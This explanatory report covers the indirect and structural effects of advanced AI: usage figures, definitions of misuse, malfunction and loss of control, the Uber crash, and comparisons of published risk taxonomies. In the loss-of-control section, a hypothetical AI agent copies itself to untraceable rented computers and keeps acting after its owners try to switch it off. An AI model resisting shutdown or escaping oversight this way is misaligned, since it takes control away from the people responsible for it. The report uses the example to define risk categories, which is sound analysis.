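# Indirect effects of advanced AI on institutions, politics and human abilities

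## Misuse, loss of control and indirect effects: the basic ideas

The indirect effects of advanced AI are the changes in people's abilities, beliefs, incentives and institutions that follow when a society uses AI widely. These changes can happen even if nobody does anything wrong and no system malfunctions. Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed skilled people at a wide range of mental work. This includes the strongest models of late 2026 and the ones their makers expect to build next. A general-purpose system can draft a contract, find the bug in a program and explain a blood test, unlike older software that does a single job, such as reading number plates.

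The better-known worries about AI are that someone will use it to do harm or that a system will go wrong. Indirect effects are harder to grasp. Nobody sets out to cause them, and the people affected have usually made a sensible choice to use AI.

### Who uses AI in late 2026, and what it can do

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom know it for the chatbot ChatGPT. That number may be too high. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts can be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many distinct people the figure represents. Sensor Tower, a research firm that measures all apps in the same way, estimated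 in May 2026 that about 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each month, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. It estimated 662 million for Google's Gemini, well below the 900 million that Google announced.

Microsoft estimates the same quantity differently, using data that its own software sends back and adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. It acknowledges in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) that this method is imperfect. By this measure, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images and the like) in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). A little over five billion people are in that age group, so this means about a billion users, which is roughly in line with the other counts.

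That billion is unevenly spread. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used such a tool in the first quarter, compared with 15.4% in developing countries. The gap grew again in the second quarter.

Estimates of how many people use AI are imprecise even in a rich country like the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. About half said they use chatbots, roughly a quarter said they use them daily, and 38% of those with jobs said they use them for tasks at work. For the same quarter, Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) put American use at 31.3% of working-age people. Pew's figure is higher even though its sample includes people aged 65 and over, about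 three-quarters of whom never use a chatbot. The estimates probably differ because Pew asked people about their own use, while Microsoft inferred use from data from their devices. It is hard to be more precise than "between a third and a half". By either estimate, a great many Americans do not use AI at all, which matters for any claim about a whole society.

What people ask AI for has also changed. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, and practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). OpenAI's consumer data cover only individual plans (OpenAI, 2026, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*), so they miss what employees do on company accounts. That is a large omission, since OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, as CTV News reported.

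The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that by the end of 2025, leading AI systems could pass licensing exams in law and medicine and answer PhD-level science questions about as well as specialists. The same systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. The report, a research review that governments launched at a 2023 summit, uses evidence from before December 2025, and the systems have improved a good deal since. Radar Digital reported that in early December 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic used AI to discover flaws in encryption that protects the internet, and Google DeepMind used it to turn thousands of scientific papers into code that a computer can check.

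The more important change for indirect effects is the move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In September OpenAI introduced agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities", so a user can assign a standing duty instead of asking one question at a time.

### Four terms

**Misuse** occurs when a person or group deliberately uses AI to cause harm or seize power. For example, a swindler might use software that works perfectly to copy a young woman's voice from a video clip, then ring her mother to ask for emergency money. Bengio and colleagues say the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, though they found little systematic data on how common it is.

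**Malfunction** is harm done by an AI system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot for the time of the last train home and misses the train because the chatbot made up the time. An agent can do more harm, since it may buy the ticket before anyone has checked the timetable. Many authors prefer the word "misalignment", which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses for AI systems that pursue outcomes in conflict with human values, whatever their developers intended. Malfunction is the wider term because it also covers systems that are not pursuing anything, as the chatbot may not have been.

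**Loss of control** is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Suppose a small firm lets an AI agent manage its orders and accounts, then later tries to switch it off. The agent has already copied itself to rented computers that nobody can trace, and it continues to place orders from there. Bengio and colleagues treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause it but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. That judgement rests on evidence from 2025 and earlier and is now dated.

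An **indirect effect** is a change in people's abilities, beliefs, incentives or institutions that results from the wide use of AI and needs neither a wrongdoer nor a malfunction. Suppose the gardeners of a town have always put their questions to an online forum, where the answers stay up for the next person. A chatbot answers faster, so one after another they ask the chatbot instead. Every gardener gains by it. A few years later the forum is dead, newcomers have no way of learning who the good gardeners are, and when a new blight turns up there is nowhere to compare notes. The chatbot's advice was sound throughout. (Analysts have stricter tests for calling an effect indirect, but the forum gives the general idea.)

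Grey and Segerie sort harms by who or what bears the main responsibility, because this shows where to intervene. The police can look for the swindler, and engineers can repair the chatbot. In the gardeners' case there is nobody to arrest and nothing to repair, and responsibility is spread across a few hundred people who each did something reasonable. Grey and Segerie call such risks "systemic", as do Bengio and colleagues, though published lists disagree about which risks the term covers. Grey and Segerie also warn that the categories overlap and that most real cases will mix them.

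### An invented example: the benefits office

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that people rely on, such as a court, a university or a tax office. The people in those roles change, but the expectation remains that somebody will do the job by rules that others can find out and plan around.

In this invented example, a ministry pays a sickness benefit to people who cannot work. For decades, about 300 caseworkers have decided the claims. A caseworker reads the form and the doctor's letter, rings the applicant if something seems inconsistent, applies the rulebook and writes down the reasons. An applicant who disagrees can appeal to a senior caseworker and then to a tribunal, a small court for such disputes. When the backlog reaches five months, the ministry hands the decisions to an AI system. The system takes four minutes to read the whole file and issue a decision with a page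 of reasons. Sixty caseworkers stay on to check a sample of decisions and deal with complaints.

A fraudster soon has a chatbot write two hundred claims in the names of real people, each with a plausible doctor's letter. He notes which phrases get claims through and uses them in the next batch. This is misuse, and the ministry can look for a culprit and take some obvious precautions, such as checking letters with the clinics that supposedly wrote them.

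Meanwhile the system wrongly refuses some honest claims from fruit pickers and other seasonal workers, because it treats any gap in a work record as a sign of hidden income. Nobody asked for this, and it is against the rules. If somebody notices the malfunction, the ministry can correct it and pay what it owes.

Now suppose the ministry has dealt with both problems and ten years have passed. Fraud is rare, and the system applies the rules as its designers intended, with fewer mistakes than the caseworkers made.

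The caseworkers who learned the work by doing it have mostly retired. Their successors have only reviewed decisions the system had already made. When the tribunal sends back an odd case and asks for a fresh human judgement, none of them is sure where to start.

Applicants receive clear reasons but have no way to discuss them with a person. A caseworker on the telephone might have learned that an applicant's "part-time job" was two afternoons a week with a dying aunt, and changed her mind. Written complaints now go to the same system, which replies with another page of reasons. Many people stop complaining, and the ministry lists the fall in complaints as a success in its annual report.

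The ministry's officials no longer understand the rules. Caseworkers used to tell them which clauses led to absurd results. Since those conversations stopped, the officials have amended the rulebook forty times, each time leaving the system to work out how the new clause fits with the old ones. When the minister asks why a widow with two children gets less than a widow with none, the officials ask the system, and nobody at the ministry can tell whether the answer is right.

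The ministry has not lost control of its system in the sense defined above, because it could still switch the system off. If it did so today, however, it could not decide any claims tomorrow.

The example also shows how the categories can overlap, since an indirect effect can do damage by removing the people who would have caught other problems. In the first year, an experienced employee would have spotted the trouble with the fruit pickers within weeks, because she knew what a seasonal worker's file looks like. In the tenth year, the same malfunction might continue for a long time, and a clever fraudster would also find it easier to avoid detection. The example only clarifies the claim and is not evidence that this happens in real offices.

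### When an indirect effect is a harm

Indirect effects can be good. In the same office, people who used to give up on the form now claim what they are legally entitled to, and some come to trust the state a little more. Bengio and colleagues point to useful applications in healthcare, scientific research and education, though rates of use again vary widely around the world.

More people report that chatbots help them than that chatbots hurt them. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, three in ten US adults said that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it. The answers on staying informed were similar. Opinion was more divided on creativity, where about one in five reported help and 11% reported harm. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Finding a tool useful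 while fearing what it will do to society is consistent with concern about indirect effects, although respondents also had other worries, such as the security of personal data. Self-reports are limited evidence because they can be accurate and still miss indirect effects. The younger caseworkers in the benefits office, for example, would have said correctly that the system helps their productivity.

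Losing an ability is not a harm in itself either. Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and it is hard to think of anyone who is worse off for it. The caseworkers' judgement was different because, besides deciding claims, which the system does better, it gave applicants a person to argue with and gave the ministry early warning of bad rules. Nobody had written down these other functions, so the ministry replaced only the deciding of claims. Whether an indirect effect does harm depends a good deal on whether the lost ability had such an unrecorded function, whether that function is still needed, and how hard it would be to get the ability back.

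The effects in the benefits office range from a single caseworker to a whole ministry, and the wider subject is also easiest to follow from small to large. This report first covers how analysts define the category, since they disagree about its boundaries. It then moves from individuals' skills and judgement to the knowledge that a society shares, the institutions that run on human judgement, the states that may come to need their citizens less, and the influence of humanity as a whole. The evidence gets thinner as the scale increases. Researchers can compare a hundred people who use AI with a hundred who don't, but they can't do that with states, so claims about the largest effects rest mostly on argument.

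## What makes an effect indirect

The gardeners who left their forum for a chatbot are an easy case, because nobody did anything wrong and the chatbot's advice was good. Real cases are messier because a company may have cut corners or a machine may also have failed, and people then disagree about whether the harm was an indirect effect, an accident or somebody's fault. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article by two political scientists, introduced the term "structural risk" and much of the other vocabulary used in that disagreement.

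### From the last link to the whole chain

In 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse, where somebody used AI unethically, and accidents, where an AI system behaved in a way nobody intended. "Accident" in this sense is roughly what "malfunction" means in this report. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read research agenda, had defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour by machine-learning systems.

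Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the ideas of misuse and accident both draw attention to the last cause in a chain. An analyst using them looks for the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way, then proposes ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty. If earlier causes also contributed, the analyst misses chances to intervene sooner.

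The earlier links in the causal chain matter because a technology changes people's incentives even when it works perfectly. It can make an attack harder to tell from a defence, for example, or let a firm move faster by giving up some safety. Competent, well-meaning people then make riskier choices than before. Some harms therefore need neither misuse nor an accident. This reasoning shows only that such harms are possible, not how common or large they are.

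AI can have an indirect effect by changing the situation people are in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an enemy strikes first. If AI becomes good enough at sifting sensor data to find submarines and missiles that were once safely hidden, even a government that only wants to defend itself must fear losing its weapons at the start of a war, so in a crisis it has a reason to escalate early. AI would then have made war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

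Existing pressures, in turn, affect how people build and use AI. The article quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought his country would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. An adversary may be reasoning in the same way. One example of structural risk in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) is that militaries move towards autonomous weapons because each fears that the other will.

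*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds a third group, feedback loops, in which each side's response worsens the situation for the other. Kilian's example is unrestricted submarine warfare, which all sides thought unthinkable before the First World War but which spread once one side began it. He admits that such cases are hard to sort because cause and effect are difficult to tell apart. The loops are probably better understood as the two directions operating in turn.

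### The test: what if one agent had behaved differently?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also suggest asking how much the risk would fall if one agent were different. On the misuse view, it would fall a good deal if a malicious person had other motives or no access to the technology. On the accident view, it would fall as much if an engineer were more careful. On a structural view, it would often stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

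An invented example shows how the test works. Twenty boats fish the same bay, and an AI fish-finder lets each catch twice as much. One skipper worries about the stock and stays in harbour two days a week. The other nineteen boats catch the fish she leaves, and the stock collapses in the same year it would have if she had kept fishing. This happens even though the fish-finder works very well and nobody has misused it.

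The answer depends, however, on who counts as an agent. If one company owns all twenty boats, or a harbour authority can set a quota, a single decision can save the fish stock. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that governments often deal with such pressures at home through regulation and liability law, but that no comparable authority exists between states. A problem can therefore pass the test when only firms count as agents and fail it once a regulator is included.

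*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, gives a later version of the test. It defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This version applies to a particular harm, whereas the 2019 version applies to a level of risk. The two can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same event, as the Uber crash below shows.

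### Four properties that people run together

Writers often describe indirect effects as unintended, free of any technical fault, remote from their cause and slow. These are four separate properties, and a harm can have any one of them without the other three:

- No harmful intent: a self-driving car mistakes a plastic bag for a child and brakes hard, and the van behind runs into it. Nobody wanted this, but the car malfunctioned and the harm followed directly, within a second or two.
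- No malfunction: the swindler's voice-copying software in the previous section works perfectly, but he means harm, and he has the money by lunchtime.
- A long causal chain: a hoaxer publishes a fake picture of a burning refinery. A trading program wrongly takes it for real and sells, other programs sell in response, a lender calls in its loans, and a pension fund on another continent has lost money before the day is over.
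- Slow onset: a resentful employee tampers with the AI that controls the humidity in an archive, so that it misreads its sensors. The paper rots over ten years. There was intent, a malfunction and only one step between the machine and the damage.

An effect is indirect, in the sense used here, if nobody intended it and no malfunction caused it. Indirect effects often involve long causal chains and appear slowly, because skills and institutions usually take years to change, but neither feature is required. In the nuclear example, the AI that finds the submarines might take years to build, but a frightened government could decide to escalate in an afternoon. Anyone who assumes that indirect effects are slow will expect to have time to notice and correct them, and in a case like this there may not be enough.

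*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also separates these properties, rating each risk on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether the AI succeeded or failed at its task, and whether the harm reached outsiders. Speed is not one of the seven, though Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Another dimension separates an initial effect from its consequences. For example, mass unemployment caused by automation is a first-order effect, and political breakdown in response to it is a second-order one. Both could be indirect by the definition used here, since neither needs a wrongdoer or a malfunction, so "indirect" does not mean the same thing as "second-order".

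### Four hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to two historical cases and two invented ones.

| Case | Did anyone intend harm? | Did the technology malfunction? | Would the risk have stayed about the same if one agent had acted differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway timetables, 1914 | Historians disagree | No | Yes, if all the powers felt the same pressure; no, if Germany wanted war |
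| Uber test car, 2018 | No | Yes | No for this crash; perhaps yes for the risk of some such crash |
| Companion app tuned for engagement | No | No | Yes, if rivals would take its users |
| Government that lawfully automates its police | No | No | No, if the government counts as one agent |

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Armies moved by train, and the schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On this account, the railways helped turn a crisis into a war while running exactly as planned.

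Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that scholars still dispute the example, and the dispute affects whether it passes the test. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military pressures overwhelmed diplomacy, partly because the continental governments gave so little thought to what a settlement might look like. Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. If Copeland is right, a different German policy could have prevented the war, so the example fails the test.

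But Germany's fear of a stronger Russia was also a product of its situation. Robert Jervis, who introduces the exchange, teaches his students the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. He writes that a student sometimes asks, "Who put the people in this situation?" That is the structural question, and it is still a fair one even if the timetables mattered less than Taylor thought, but 1914 is weak evidence that technology alone can cause a war.

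In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

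Nine months after the article appeared, the US National Transportation Safety Board published its full investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report confirms that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2018) had reported from the board's preliminary findings that the system classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. So the commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right.

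Uber had designed the car to leave emergencies to the human operator and had switched off the manufacturer's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The operator was looking at her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported.

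The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A change in one person's behaviour or, quite possibly, in one system's safety controls could therefore have saved Herzberg, so the case probably doesn't count as structural under Shah and colleagues' wording. But the board also described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A more careful operator in that car would have done little to reduce the risk from the company's other cars. The case is therefore at least partly structural under the 2019 wording, which concerns the level of risk.

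Suppose a firm sells a chatbot that acts as a friend, and tunes it to keep people talking. The app works as its makers intended, and some lonely users gradually stop seeing other people. If the firm makes the app less absorbing, many of those users may move to a rival that hasn't done the same. The effect therefore counts as indirect if the firm has several strong rivals, but not if it has none, because then the firm could remove most of the risk by itself.

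Suppose a parliament votes, openly and lawfully, to replace most police officers with machines, and crime falls. Some years later, a government that wants to break up a peaceful protest no longer needs thousands of officers to agree. Nobody broke a law or built a faulty machine, so the government's reduced need for officers' agreement is an indirect effect in the plain sense. But the parliament could have voted against the change, so the case fails the test if the whole government counts as one agent. An order to attack the protesters would be misuse, which the earlier, lawful change would have made easier.

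The police case shows that the test is narrower than the definition. The test covers only harms that agents can prevent only by acting together, while the definition also includes harms that a single legislature could have prevented but had no obvious reason to.

### Does "accident" hide negligence?

Now suppose that the companion-app firm's own researchers had warned that its users were becoming isolated, and that managers ignored the warning. Nobody intended harm and the software still works as designed, but most people would say that the managers did wrong. The condition that nobody intended harm therefore doesn't rule out wrongdoing, and the old division into accident and misuse has no obvious place for cases where someone did wrong without intending harm.

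Krueger (2023) discusses this gap in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests malicious intent, although hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He instead expects people to accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, so he considers most existential risk from AI to be structural, like climate change.

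Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" seems to him to invite blame when it is applied to a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to take more care, even though their incentives push them to take less.

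Other replies were about ordinary usage. Olivier Coutu pointed out that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident", which to him sounds like an excuse. Steven Byrnes replied that the official commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. Coutu would have preferred to call that an "incident". Byrnes also wanted to keep some way of separating disasters that an AI's designers wanted from those they did not, since newcomers tend to assume that talk of catastrophe is about villains. These replies do not answer Krueger's narrower complaint that accident and misuse together leave out some disasters, however "accident" is defined. Byrnes agreed with this complaint and gave the example of a war in which both sides use AI as they intend and the crossfire kills everyone.

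Shah is also right that "structural" can itself become an excuse. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX. "Normalization of deviance" means that people get used to breaking their own safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. Barkett and colleagues argue that the same pressures act on AI companies, however capable their systems become. The three cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often such behaviour ends badly. They do illustrate how an organisation's incentives and a person's negligence can both cause the same event, and a manager who ignores a warning under deadline pressure is still responsible for ignoring it.

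The law already makes finer distinctions. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) lists five grades: harm that somebody intends, a side effect they know will happen, one they know might happen, one they should have foreseen, and one nobody could have expected them to foresee. The firm that filed away the warning belongs somewhere in the middle. Only the last grade is an accident in the sense that Krueger dislikes.

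### A kind of harm, or a way of looking at harm?

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their post because they kept getting confused about the boundaries of structural risk. They concluded that "structural" is mainly a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk. They add that people can still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries will be vague.

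In a later comment, a co-author of the post went further, writing that when something goes wrong, the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture. He thought it unclear what it would mean to label a case by what "mostly" caused it, and he had come to find the labels more confusing than useful.

There are good reasons to ask about each cause of a harm separately instead of putting the harm in one category. Kilian holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so a structural category would overlap with most of the others and do little to separate risks. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk are not a categorisation, because many real cases will mix them. The causes of the Uber crash included a distracted operator, software that failed to recognise a pedestrian and engineers under pressure. Each calls for a different remedy, and a single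 label would leave out two of the three.

But the perspective does not fully replace the category. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves accept that some risks, such as the loss of privacy as surveillance becomes more profitable, need neither bad intent nor incompetence. We can find such cases by imagining that every wrongdoer is removed and every fault repaired, then asking how much of the harm remains. Very little remains in the case of the Uber car, while all of it remains in the case of the twenty fishing boats. The benefits office in the previous section still could not decide a claim without its system, even after it had dealt with its fraudster and its faulty refusals.

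An effect is therefore best understood as indirect to the degree that its damage would remain even if any culprit were arrested and any faulty system repaired. The structural perspective is useful for any harm, but the term "indirect effect" is worth keeping for cases where a large part of the damage would remain. Deciding how large that part is usually requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, as historians of the outbreak of war in 1914 have found.

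## How published classifications of AI risk place these effects

An effect can be more or less indirect, but most published lists of AI risks sort harms into separate categories. The choice of category matters because people use these lists to divide up work, and a harm that falls between two categories can easily end up with no one responsible for it. Peter Slattery, who helped build one of the largest lists, said that a recent expert study aimed to find out "who needs to do what differently", according to MIT Sloan.

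### What each scheme sorts by

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks in the *International AI Safety Report* by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that come from the wide use of AI across a society, so most indirect effects belong in this category. The 2025 edition listed six systemic risks, including market concentration, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition covers only two, the labour market and human autonomy. It treats the loss of skills under autonomy.

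Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind classify AI risks by who, if anyone, intended the harm. They call it misuse if the user did, misalignment if the AI system knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and a mistake if the system caused harm without knowing it. Their fourth category is structural risks. The paper proposes technical measures only against misuse and misalignment.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines the AI of the near future as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might turn hostile (autonomy risks). Terrorists might hire its people (misuse for destruction), or a dictator might control it (misuse for seizing power). Even if it is peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work (economic disruption). He groups whatever else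 could go wrong under "indirect effects".

The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify AI risks by accountability in *TASRA* (2023). They ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. This gives six types, ranging from harm caused by many developers, none of whom is clearly responsible, to harm from weapons that states deliberately build.

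The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database, sorts risks mainly by the kind of hazard or harm. Its makers drew on 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They arrived at 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* groups into seven domains. The makers also classify risks separately by cause, because they could not fit broad labels such as "diffusion of responsibility" and narrow ones such as "noisy training data" into a single system.

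| Scheme | What it sorts by | Categories | Where most indirect effects go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Cause | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Amodei, 2026 | What a security adviser would worry about | Autonomy; misuse for destruction; misuse for seizing power; economic disruption; indirect effects | Economic disruption and indirect effects |
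| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Who, if anyone, intended the harm | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | Structural risks |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Kind of hazard or harm | 24 subdomains in seven domains | Several subdomains, mostly under misinformation, human–computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Who is accountable | Diffusion of responsibility; bigger than expected; worse than expected; wilful indifference; criminal weaponization; state weaponization | Any of the first four |

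Few classifications have a category for harms that no agent causes. One that Chin describes sorts global catastrophic risks by how advanced the AI is and by whose agency is involved, and it includes "no agency" as an option.

### Amodei's narrower "indirect effects"

Amodei also uses the term "indirect effects", but with a different meaning from this report. It is his last category of risk, a catch-all for "unknown unknowns", especially problems that follow from good advances in AI and the faster science they bring. He asks the reader to suppose that the other four risks are under control and that a century of scientific and economic progress has happened in a decade. He gives three examples and says the list cannot, by its nature, be complete.

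His first example is fast progress in biology. People might live much longer or find ways to raise human intelligence, but doing so might also make them less stable or more eager for power. He also mentions "uploads", which are human minds running as software, and finds some of their risks disquieting.

The next risk Amodei describes is that AI changes human life in an unhealthy way without attacking or oppressing anybody. An AI might invent a religion and convert millions of people to it. People might become addicted to talking to AI systems, or let a system watch everything they do and tell them what to say next. Amodei writes that such a person might have a "good" life but no freedom or pride in achievement. He sees early hints of this risk in suicides and in romantic attachments to chatbots.

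Amodei's last example is loss of purpose. He thinks that people can find meaning without being the best at anything, but that society would first have to stop tying self-worth to economic value and might handle that change badly.

The unhealthy changes are indirect effects in the wider sense too, since he expects them to arise from ordinary business incentives and transactions that people agree to. But he discusses other effects that this report counts as indirect elsewhere in his essay, such as his worry, covered under economic disruption, that ordinary citizens will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs them. His category also includes some things that fit the wider sense poorly. If a treatment to raise intelligence goes wrong, the immediate cause is the treatment, and AI contributed mainly by helping scientists invent it sooner.

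Read alone, the essay's "Indirect effects" section therefore gives an odd idea of the subject. It includes digital minds and new religions but leaves out job loss, and it assumes far more powerful AI than many indirect effects need. For example, the chatbots of a few years ago could be enough to make the gardeners' forum die out.

### "Systemic risk" in European law

The word "systemic" is more confusing, because its legal meaning in the European Union is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the Safety Report. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act (2024) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety,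 public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale as other firms build on the model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, makes this more concrete. It names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
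- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the deliberate distortion of what large numbers of people, or people with important decisions to make, believe or do

In this report's terms, most of these risks are misuse or loss of control. Manipulation comes closest to an indirect effect, but the code describes it as strategic, so someone or something is usually doing it deliberately.

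Most indirect effects fall outside the legal meaning because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. The caseworkers in the invented benefits office lost their judgement because a system took over their work, and a much less advanced model could have done the same. The legal duties also fall on the companies that make the models, while an indirect effect depends heavily on how thousands of offices, schools and families use them.

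The code only partly excludes indirect effects. "Society as a whole" is a broad phrase, and the code also has signatories consider other risks, such as those involving public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. A company could take indirect effects seriously under these headings, but it has much more freedom to decide that they do not qualify than it has with biological weapons.

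An engineered epidemic is a systemic risk under EU law, but the Safety Report classifies it as malicious use. The Safety Report does treat a profession's slow loss of skill as a systemic risk, which EU law probably does not. A company's statement that it "assesses systemic risks" is therefore unclear unless the company says which definition it uses.

### Where the loss of a skill would go

Suppose that a country's bridge inspectors used to judge cracks by looking at them closely and tapping the steel with a hammer. Several competing firms now use camera drones and have a general-purpose AI model judge the cracks, which it does better than most inspectors. Ten years later, no bridge has fallen, but hardly any inspector can judge a crack without the model.

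The Safety Report would class this as a systemic risk to human autonomy. The report's main readers are governments, and the obvious body to act is the authority that licenses inspectors, which could require them to judge a few bridges a year without AI. If the inspectors had also lost their jobs, the change would be a labour-market risk too, and a matter for the employment ministry.

Under Shah and colleagues' wording, whether a loss of skill is structural depends on whose skill is lost. One inspector's loss is not structural, because she could keep her skill by practising at weekends. The whole profession's loss probably is, because a firm that pays for practice has to charge more and may lose contracts to firms that don't. The problem then falls outside the technical work the paper proposes. But if the model misses a crack and no inspector can notice, the harm is also a mistake, and the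 developer's engineers can work on fixing the model.

Amodei's essay has no category that obviously fits the inspectors. The closest is unhealthy changes to human life, for which he suggests AI systems that have "their users' long-term interests at heart". That remedy would be the AI company's responsibility, and the company might have the model ask for the inspector's opinion before giving its own. If the main worry is unemployment, the inspectors belong under economic disruption, where his remedies include employers using AI to do more instead of cutting staff, philanthropy from the rich, and higher taxes on very large fortunes or on AI companies.

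Critch and Russell's scheme classifies the same loss of skill among inspectors differently depending on how many companies made the system and what they knew. If many companies supplied the models and none made much difference alone, the harm counts as diffusion of responsibility, and the remedy has to be a common rule. If a single company sold the system sincerely believing it would do only good, the harm is "worse than expected", and the company should have studied the effects on inspectors first. If the company kept selling after its own staff warned that inspectors were losing their skills, the harm counts as wilful indifference, and a court or regulator might step in.

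Critch and Russell tell a similar story as an example of their category "worse than expected". A technology company releases an assistant that drafts emails and offers short, catchy reasons for sending them. People get used to accepting such reasons at work, and eventually voters lose interest in detailed political argument. This is also an indirect effect, but the "worse than expected" label emphasizes what the company failed to foresee.

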